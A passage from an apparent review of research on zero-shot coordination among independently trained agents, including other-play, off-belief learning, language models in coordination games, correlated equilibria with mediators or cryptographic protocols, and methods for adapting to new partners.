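Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider the solution unsatisfactory, because a shared random seed is an arbitrary agreement made in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. A preference for simple strategies would be a less arbitrary reason to repeat instead of switching, but a tie-breaking rule can only select from the solutions that other-play finds, and in some games none of them is good. This happens in a three-round version of the lever game, where one agent has an extra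 task in the last round. The task has no bearing on the earlier rounds, but it distinguishes the agents, and every best solution under other-play then assigns one particular agent to change levers after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues think that the agents should instead choose at random, as they do in the two-round game.

They therefore propose a stricter problem, in which developers may share general ideas for an algorithm but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague, which makes the new problem hard to state mathematically.

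### Different code as well as different seeds

Most tests of zero-shot coordination use one program and change only the random seed. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues wrote 22 implementations of other-play for the cooperative game Yokai. The implementations differed in details such as network type, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and how heavily the algorithm discounts later rewards. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies.

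Wolski and colleagues discarded the half of the implementations that scored below 5 in self-play. Among the remaining 11, agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 when paired, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. The second figure is within the 95% confidence interval for the first (4.61 to 5.17), so the test gave no evidence that different code causes additional losses.

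Discarding weak implementations doesn't undermine the result much, since a developer can check an agent's self-play score before releasing it. A more serious limitation is that one team wrote all the versions by changing known settings of a single base algorithm. Independent developers might also disagree about which symmetries to include, which the experiment didn't test. Network design did matter in Hanabi, where Hu and colleagues' simplest networks worked almost perfectly with one another, but larger ones developed more varied strategies and lost points with new partners. Wolski and colleagues didn't test Hanabi or methods other than other-play.

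### Off-belief learning

Relabelling removes only conventions that depend on symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a method that controls how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. In ordinary self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on when the partner gives it, and the partner chooses when to give it based on how the agent will respond. Because each depends on the other, a hint can have many self-consistent meanings, and any of them can become a convention.

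Off-belief learning avoids the circle by fixing the interpretation in advance:

1. The developer chooses a base policy. For the first level of training, it picks actions completely at random.
2. Whenever the agent has to act, a belief model estimates the hidden state of the game, such as the agent's own cards, as if the base policy had chosen every past action.
3. The training program draws imaginary states from these beliefs, and the agent learns which actions do best in them.

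If the partner chose its hint at random, the choice reveals nothing, and the agent can use only what the hint literally states. *Off-Belief Learning* calls such play grounded.

A game called Cat & Dog shows the effect and its downside. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can end the game for a reward of 1, remove the wall for a penalty of 5 so that Bob sees the animal too, or send Bob a signal, without penalty, by turning a light on or leaving it off. Bob can then guess the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or stop for a reward of 0.5. All rewards are shared. Two conventions are perfect, since "on" could mean either animal, and each earns 10.

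If Bob assumes that the light is random, guessing from it yields 0 on average, so he stops and they get 0.5. Alice does better by removing the wall, which gives them 10 − 5 = 5. Separately trained agents can all find this solution, but it yields half as much as a shared convention. If a partner shares Alice's convention with probability p, using the light yields 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, so removing the wall is better when p is below 3/4.

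Developers can then bring conventions back one level at a time. At level 2, the agent interprets past actions as if the level-1 agent had chosen them, at level 3 as if the level-2 agent had, and so on. According to *Off-Belief Learning*, each level has a unique optimal policy given the beliefs from the level below. Separate runs should therefore learn compatible strategies at every level, even though agents can infer more from actions at each new level.

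*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that level-5 agents average 24.16 points in Hanabi, about the same as the older self-play agents. Avoiding arbitrary conventions therefore need not lower scores much once the higher levels have added other conventions.

### Locating conventions in agents and people

If agents do worse with new partners, they probably had some convention, but the drop doesn't show what it was. Fukushima and Puphal measure conventions directly in Hanabi. Each time a player plays a card, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual failure rate. A player who interprets hints only literally should have a gap near zero.

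For off-belief agents, the gap is 1.57 percentage points at level 1 and 21.68 at level 5. For people, it is 26.16 points in 9,017 plays from an online platform and 27.62 in a separate collection of 1,858 games. The gap doesn't measure skill, since level-5 agents outscore the people on the online platform by 24.16 to 18.52.

One situation accounts for three quarters of the gap at level 5. When a partner hints the colour of a card, the agent usually plays that card at once, even though it doesn't know the number. If the hint conveyed only the colour, these plays would have a 41.1% chance of failure, but only 0.8% of them fail. The agents have learned that a colour hint means "play this card", and people use the hint in much the same way.

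The largest difference is in hints that point to one card but are meant to make the partner play another. When people play an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint on a different card, the literal chance of failure is 69.6%, but only 5.7% of these plays fail. Level-5 agents rarely make such plays. The platform's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions that includes this one, so these players learned it together in advance. An off-belief agent paired with one of them would agree on the common colour hint but probably miss the indirect one.

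Fukushima and Puphal also blocked conventions in level-5 agents to measure how much each contributed to the score. When they prevented agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the score fell by 2.03 points, and the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When they banned every play of a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points. Agents that could retrain would probably lose less.

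Conventions can also substitute for one another. Blocking the eight that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 1.84 points, but the drops from blocking each one separately add up to only 0.77. Blocking the most important of the eight lowered the score by only 0.12 points more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, a difference that could be due to chance. If losing a single convention hardly lowers the score, training does little to favor one convention over another, and separate runs can easily end up with different ones.

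### Language models as players

Language models read a description of the game in words, which other-play assumes players lack. If different models attach the same meanings to the words, they could use focal points as Schelling's subjects did.

Hayler and colleagues tested this with nine small cooperative games. Their text agents choose one action at a time. Code agents write programs that cover both players' roles, and the researchers pair one role from one program with the other role from a different program. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that they would play with independently developed partners. The table gives code agents' average scores in Cat & Dog.

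| Model | Both roles from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Nearly all the programs used the light, although removing the wall would have guaranteed 5 points with any sensible partner. Many chose a convention by putting the words in order. Some matched "cat" with "on" because each came first in its pair. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matches "cat" with "off". There was a reason for each model's convention, but the reasons led to opposite choices. Alphabetical order can also differ between languages, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

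More capable models did not reliably do better. As text agents playing Alice, the small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 went from removing the wall in 0% of games to 74% with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11% even at its highest reasoning setting.

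### Shared training data and copies of one model

Models trained on similar text might favor the same options. None of these experiments varied the training data, so they can't isolate its effect, but they show where different models agree. In one game, the players pick a row and a column of a large table in which many cells give the top reward of 1. Programs written by different models averaged 0.93, so they mostly settled on the same cell. In a two-player version of Tiny Hanabi with two equally good conventions, programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 by matching letters and numbers in order. Playing safe would have scored 8.

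The description of a game can also draw attention to one option while the payoffs favor another. In another game, one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever is marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Either choice is reasonable, but two agents fail if they choose differently. Similar training data therefore seems to help when the description makes one option obvious, but much less when it suggests several. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 models with people in such games, warns that a model and a person may also fail to coordinate if they find different options salient.

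Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence about different models. Suppose model A uses convention k with probability pₖ and model B uses it with probability qₖ. As with separate training runs, two copies of A agree with probability Σ pₖ². For the two different models,

chance that A and B agree = Σ pₖqₖ ≤ √(Σ pₖ² × Σ qₖ²)

If each model always uses one convention, copies of either model always agree, but A and B may agree always or never. High agreement among copies only raises the upper limit on agreement between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistent models in Cat & Dog, and they had the lowest average scores with other models. (The scores for two programs by the same model come from only three pairings each, so the intermediate ones are very uncertain.)

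Disagreement among copies is more informative. If model A chooses between two conventions with equal probability, it agrees only half the time with any model that uses either one.

Knowing that the partner is a copy doesn't necessarily help either. When Hayler and colleagues told text agents that they were playing with an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75%. It turned the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information. The model acted as if it shared a convention with its copy, but it didn't follow one.

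### Giving language models a common rule

Other-play works because developers agree on a learning rule before they know the game. Hayler and colleagues tried the same approach with language models by adding one short instruction to every prompt, which was to reject any plan that depended on an arbitrary convention or on roles that the players could swap. In a Cat & Dog test with four models as text agents, every pairing then removed the wall and scored 5. For code agents, the average score between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

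The instruction helped code agents in only one other game, and it didn't improve text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi. A program that searched for better instructions produced one about a third as long, with advice to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations. This shorter instruction worked better than the hand-written one for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, but it improved results only modestly when different models played together.

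Such instructions can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game similar to Cat & Dog, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 points without the instruction, because they established a convention during play and kept using it. With the instruction, they took the safe option every round and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to have the same weakness, because it treats the partner's past actions as random and so ignores any convention the two agents have just established.

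## Supplying correlation again when agents meet

Agents that reject every arbitrary convention also lose the benefits of sharing one. They can avoid this loss if something correlates their play when they meet, such as a mediator who tells each agent what to do, a random signal they all see, a random seed their programs share, or a conversation before the game.

### What a shared signal is worth

In the crossing game, the best correlated equilibrium gives the two drivers a total of 10.5, compared with 9⅓ in the mixed equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports the same two numbers and describes the mediator as a random seed broadcast to both policies before they act. Each driver must see only its own part of the result, as with a mediator's recommendations. If both drivers can read the whole seed, they can only use it to choose among Nash equilibria, so their total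 can't rise above 9⅓.

A public signal is enough when the players need only such a choice, as with the visible coin in the battle of the sexes. A shared seed can replace the coin, because two programs that start the same random number generator from the same seed produce the same tosses without exchanging messages. But if one program skips a draw, the tosses become unrelated, and agents in the coordination game again match only half the time.

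A signal can be worth far more to a team that faces an opponent. Basilico and colleagues (2017) studied games in which the team members all receive the same payoff and one adversary tries to minimise it. They defined the price of uncorrelation as the highest payoff the team can guarantee with correlated strategies, divided by the highest it can guarantee when the members randomise independently.

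Suppose a fugitive hides in one of m places, and two searchers catch him only if both go there. If they randomly pick one place to search together, they catch him with probability 1/m. If they search independently, the best they can do is choose uniformly, which gives 1/m². With ten places, the shared choice raises their chance from 1% to 10%, or from 0.1% to 10% if there are three searchers and all must go there. In general, with n players including the fugitive, the shared choice multiplies the searchers' chance by m^(n−2).

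No game of this kind has a higher price if each team member has m actions and the payoffs are never negative. To see why, take the team's best correlated plan, let one member play its marginal strategy, and let the other n − 2 members choose uniformly:

1. The first member plays its part of any joint action at least as often as the plan calls for that joint action.
2. The others all play their parts with probability 1/m^(n−2).
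3. Every joint action therefore keeps at least 1/m^(n−2) of its original probability, and the team keeps at least that share of its payoff against every move by the adversary.

The adversary must not learn the signal. A fugitive who knows the searchers' seed can always hide somewhere else.

### Replacing the mediator with conversation

Players may have no mediator they all trust. Bárány and Füredi (1983), in *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, give a fair procedure for three or more people to play poker when they can only talk by telephone. The players deal the cards by exchanging messages, without anyone learning another player's hand.

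Two players can't replace a mediator's private recommendations with plain conversation, because each hears everything the other says. Suppose they start with independent private coin tosses and then talk. Once we know the whole conversation, one player's tosses give no further information about the other's. Their actions are therefore independent given the conversation, and have to form a Nash equilibrium. The players can still create a public coin toss by both saying "heads" or "tails" at the same moment and letting a match stand for one outcome. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't influence the result.

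With more players, two of them can exchange messages that the others don't hear. Imre Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that four or more players can always draw a joint action from a given distribution so that each learns only their own action. Every correlated equilibrium of their game then becomes a Nash equilibrium of a longer game that begins with this exchange of messages. In his procedure, each player receives the same message from two others, so if one of them lies, the two versions differ. In 1990, Françoise Forges worked on a universal mechanism, in which one form of conversation would serve for all the equilibria.

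*A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) uses encryption to get around the obstacle for two players. Both players still see every message, but neither has the computing power to extract the other's secrets. To reach the best correlated equilibrium of the crossing game, the drivers start from a list of four pairs of recommendations: yield–yield twice, yield–go once and go–yield once.

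1. The row driver shuffles the list, encrypts the two halves of each pair separately, and sends the result to the column driver.
2. The column driver picks one encrypted pair at random. It disguises row's half so that row can't tell which pair it came from, and adds a secret random number to its own half. The encryption method allows both changes without decryption.
3. The row driver decrypts both halves. The first is its own recommendation. The second is column's recommendation, hidden by the random number, and row sends it back.
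4. The column driver subtracts the number and reads its recommendation.

At each step the players also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they followed the rules without revealing anything else. The number of messages doesn't grow with the length of the list.

Row learns its recommendation before column does, so it could stop after step 3. Column can discourage this by threatening to play whatever hurts row most. In the crossing game that means going, which limits row's payoff to 2. The threat is credible because row will yield if it expects column to go, and going is column's best reply to yielding. In the stag hunt with sabotage, the worst punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff by 5, so a player who cared only about its own payoff wouldn't carry it out.

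Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen prove in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games, every cryptographic replacement for the mediator relies on such empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* modifies the procedure by Dodis and colleagues to avoid these threats for some correlated equilibria. For four-player games, however, Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024) show that conversation can produce essentially every correlated equilibrium while each player acts rationally at every stage, given its beliefs.

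All these results assume that the players already agree on the procedure, the list and the meaning of the messages. Agents from separate training runs may not agree on any of them.

### A signal does not settle its own meaning

Suppose the row driver learned to yield on red and go on green, and the column driver learned the reverse. The traffic light always shows red to one of them and green to the other. When row sees green, column sees red, and both go. When row sees red, both yield. Each driver gets (0 + 6)/2 = 3 on average. That is less than the 4.5 they would get if they read the light the same way, and less than the 3.75 they would get if each tossed its own coin.

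A driver who doesn't know how its partner reads the light could ignore the light and always yield. The partner goes half the time under either reading, so always yielding earns 4 on average. If a share p of partners read the light as the driver does, following it earns 4.5p + 3(1 − p), which exceeds 4 only when p is above 2/3. The agents therefore face another equilibrium selection problem, this time over which reading of the light to use.

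Richer signals have more possible meanings. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) describes a game of 16 rounds in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob then guesses the number or declines to guess. He gets 1 for a right guess, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Each pair that trains together develops its own code, and there are 24 codes that give every number its own signal. Two of these codes chosen at random agree on one of the four numbers on average, so if Bob uses his own code to guess with a new Alice, he can expect to lose half a point per round.

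In this game, Bob learns the true number after every round. If Alice keeps to her code, he can decline to guess the first time he sees each signal and guess correctly whenever it recurs, so he gives up at most four of the 16 points. This would not work in a single round, because Bob would have no earlier feedback to learn from.

Agents may also ignore a signal. If one player ignores it, the other gains nothing by following it, so it is always an equilibrium for everyone to ignore it and play some Nash equilibrium. Training that only removes incentives to deviate can therefore stop there. A student dissertation, *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation* (Sampat, 2026), may be an example. It gave two neural networks the payoffs of a new coordination game at each step, together with a private recommendation for each network. The networks learned to reduce their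 incentive to deviate, but they ended up always choosing the same action, whatever the recommendation, and met the test for following signals in none of the new games. When they were first trained only on games where following the recommendations gave higher payoffs than any Nash equilibrium, they met the test in 43% of the new games.

This is weak evidence of a failure, since always choosing the same action can be good play in a coordination game. Sampat reports that the networks learned to follow the signal when the loss became the gain from disobeying each recommendation. But in the published formula, a player's loss depends on the mediator's recommendation and the opponent's strategy, not on the player's own strategy. A network couldn't lower this loss by changing its own play, so the formula doesn't explain the improvement.

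Payments can give agents a reason to take signals into account. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), a principal announces in each round how it will draw private signals and how its payments will depend on the signals and actions. The agents then decide how to respond to each signal they might receive. The principal can steer them to a correlated equilibrium if each agent's regret vanishes for every signal separately. A learner whose regret vanishes only on average over all signals might not meet this condition.

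### Training policies together with a mediator

Developers can also plan for a mediator from the start. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* introduces joint policy-space response oracles (JPSRO), a method that builds up a set of complete policies for each player and a distribution over combinations of them:

1. The program pairs the existing policies with one another and records the average payoffs in a table.
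2. It treats each policy as a single action and finds a correlated equilibrium, or a coarse one, of the game in the table.
3. For each player, it trains a new policy that does as well as possible against the other players' policies under that distribution.
4. It adds the new policies to the table and repeats the process until no new policy brings a gain.

The result is a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game, in which the mediator recommends a whole policy before play begins and doesn't have to give further recommendations during the game.

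Step 2 needs a rule for choosing among equilibria. Maximising the total payoff may leave several candidates, and in a constant-sum game it leaves all of them. JPSRO can instead use the maximum-Gini rule, which chooses the equilibrium σ with the highest Gini impurity,

1 − Σ σ(s)², summed over all joint actions s

This number is highest when all joint actions are equally likely. Exactly one correlated equilibrium maximises it, because the set of correlated equilibria is convex and the objective is strictly concave. Standard quadratic programming software can find this equilibrium.

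The rule makes the choice unique but doesn't aim for high payoffs. Applied to the crossing game, it gives the following distribution:

| | Column yields | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 9/34 | 10/34 |
| Row goes | 10/34 | 5/34 |

Each driver gets about 4.24, less than in the mixed equilibrium, and the drivers crash in 15% of rounds. A stricter version of the rule first makes the obedience conditions hold by as wide a margin as possible. In the crossing game, this version selects the fair traffic light, which gives each driver 4.5 and never causes a crash. It also selects a fair coin toss in the JPSRO paper's traffic example.

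When the agents are deployed, they need a trusted device that draws a combination of policies and privately recommends one to each player. The device needs all the players' payoffs to compute the distribution, and each player needs the policies that the device might recommend. One operator that runs all the agents can arrange this. The unique rule is less helpful for agents from separate developers, because it picks one distribution only for a given payoff table. Two developers who run JPSRO separately may train different policies, fill in different tables and get different distributions. The paper also points out that having a device doesn't settle which distribution it should use.

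### Letting agents go on learning

Morrill and colleagues propose deploying the learning algorithm itself instead of a fixed strategy it produced. A no-regret learner, which they call "rational in hindsight", can become correlated with its new partners if it keeps learning. Its no-regret guarantee then covers the rounds it plays with them, however irrational they are.

The guarantee is an average, and it says little about the first encounters. For a game of T rounds, the standard bound on Hedge's average regret is

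R √(ln m / 2T)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs and m is the number of actions. In the crossing game, with R = 7 and m = 2, this is about 4.1/√T. After ten rounds, the learner may still fall short of the best fixed action by 1.3 per round. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, it needs about 1,700 rounds. In a game that is played only once, the learner has nothing to learn from, and its action is no better informed than that of a fixed strategy.

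The bound is a worst case, and learning is often much faster. In the coordination game, a regret-matching learner that meets a fixed a-player loses at most one round. If it starts with b, its regret for a becomes positive and it switches. Two such learners can take longer, because if they start with different actions, both switch and fail to match again in the second round. Their regrets for the two actions are then equal, so each chooses at random in the third round, and they have an even chance of matching. In larger games the delay can be severe, as it was for the re-paired sellers in the pricing experiments.

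Vanishing regret doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium either. Suppose a learner in the stag hunt always hunts hare, and its partner copies the learner's previous action. Both then hunt hare and get 3 each round. The learner has no regret, because hunting stag would have earned 0 in each of these rounds. If it switched to stag for good, it would get 0 once, and then both would get 4 in every later round. The learner's total would catch up after three of those rounds and be higher from then on. Hindsight regret doesn't count this gain because it holds the partner's actions fixed.

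Continued learning therefore suits long relationships in which early mistakes do little harm. If the first rounds are dangerous, a developer could start the learner from a strategy with low vulnerability and let it adapt.

### Testing what a partner can do

A trained agent can adapt faster than a general learning rule if it has practised with many kinds of partner. Developers usually train a varied population of partners, then train one agent to work with all of them. If every partner in the population sticks to a fixed convention, the agent learns only to adopt its partner's convention, however poor, and never learns that some partners would accept a better one.

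Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, add partners that can adapt within limits:

1. They train agents by self-play, pair all of them, and group agents that score similarly with the same partners. Each group counts as one convention.
2. They train adaptive partners, each on only some of the conventions.
3. They train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

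The final agent has to find out which conventions its partner knows, so it tries a better convention for a few steps and gives in if the partner doesn't follow. In a 20-round matching game with a partner fixed on the worst convention, it held out for three to six steps, while most earlier methods gave in within one to three.

The table shows normalised scores in the versions of three games where every convention has a different value. In the second game, the agents must meet at one of six landmarks, and in the third, they divide the work of building an object. The middle column gives the score of the best of seven comparison methods, which differs between rows.

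| Game and partner | Best comparison method | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, fixed partners | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching, adaptive partners | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks, fixed partners | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks, adaptive partners | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building, fixed partners | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Building, adaptive partners | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The largest gain is in the building game, where the other methods often deadlocked because each agent waited for the other to commit. Sriraman and colleagues summarise the results as a gain of 10–50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0–5% with fixed ones when the conventions differ in value. The loss was sometimes larger, as in the building game with only partly different values, where ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, almost 9% below the best comparison method. When all the conventions in that game were equally good, it scored about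 8% below the best method with fixed partners.

The test partners came from a small set of conventions that the researchers knew in advance. A partner with a convention that no training agent had learned would be a harder test. Probing also takes time and can involve a few failures, so it can't help in a single round.

### Choosing a specialist for each partner

Ni and colleagues argue that one agent trained for every partner tends to settle on a compromise that suits none of them very well. They also group the training partners by how well they work together. The similarity of two pairs, A and B, is

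s(A, B) = (total score after swapping partners) / (total score with the original partners)

The similarity is 0 if two pairs follow incompatible conventions and earn nothing after swapping, and 1 if swapping makes no difference. The method then trains one specialist for each group.

The agent chooses a specialist during play by predicting what its partner intends to do next, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish. It makes this prediction with one network trained on all the groups and with a separate network for each group. It then picks the specialist for the group whose network's predictions best match those of the general network.

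The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup within 400 time steps. They trained ten partners and tested with ten others that had learned from different reward functions. The specialists equalled or beat a single general agent in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, the specialists' advantage grew as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75.

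At the start of each game, the agent has not yet observed its partner, so it picks a specialist at random. A wrong pick does little harm when the agent has 400 time steps in which to correct it. The method also depends on a list of 44 possible intentions that the researchers wrote for Overcooked, although shorter lists gave similar average scores.

### Showing a partner where one is looking

People who want to pick the same object can look at it and watch where the other person looks. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) describes MATE, a method that gives trained agents a similar channel. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how strongly the network weighs each part of its input image. At every step, the agent receives its partner's map from the previous step. MATE combines this with other-play, so the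 agents can't rely on names for colours or positions, and with an extra training objective that draws each agent's attention to the objects its partner will attend to next.

The simplest test is a game with five cards. The agents have seven steps to look at the cards, and then each privately picks one. They get 1 if they pick the same card and 0 otherwise, so picking at random scores 0.2 on average. Ordinary self-play agents always matched their training partners but did no better than chance with agents from other runs. Agents trained with other-play alone stayed at chance with both, because other-play removed the arbitrary conventions without replacing them. MATE agents scored 0.872 with their training partners and 0.823 with new ones, over 48 runs.

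The researchers then removed one component at a time:

- Without other-play, the agents matched perfectly with training partners and only at chance with new ones, since they had gone back to private conventions.
- Without the partner's attention map, they did no better than agents trained by other-play alone.
- Without the objective that ties attention to objects, they also stayed at chance, even though they still exchanged maps.

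The last result is direct evidence that a channel is not enough. The agents received a signal from each other, but training had not connected it to the cards.

In the card game, agents that can see which card the other is looking at could coordinate using a simple rule. Each starts by looking at a random card. Whenever they are looking at different cards, each tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or copy the other. They then match at the next step with probability 1/2, and once they match they stay together. After seven steps and the final choice, they would fail in fewer than 1% of games. MATE's 0.823 is far above chance, but well below what this rule could reach with the same information.

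The other two tests were more complex. In the first, both agents had to collect each apple together. The second was a version of Overcooked in which only one cook could see the recipe.

| Game and method | Training partner | New partner |
|---|---|---|
| Apples, self-play | 0.356 | 0.229 |
| Apples, MATE | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Overcooked, self-play | 167.6 | 104.2 |
| Overcooked, MATE | 143.3 | 132.2 |

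In Overcooked, MATE scored lower with training partners but higher with new ones. Its lead with new partners is uncertain, because a method that simply makes agents act more randomly during training scored 125.3 with them, with a standard error of 14.4. The cooks' views overlapped in only 262 of 400 time steps, and then only over a small area, which limited how much shared attention could help.

All the new partners in these tests were MATE agents that differed only in the random seed. They sent attention maps that had the same format and referred to the same image, so each agent could tell which object its partner meant. Benintendi and colleagues haven't tested the method with people. An agent of another design might have no attention map to send, or might send one that a MATE agent can't interpret.
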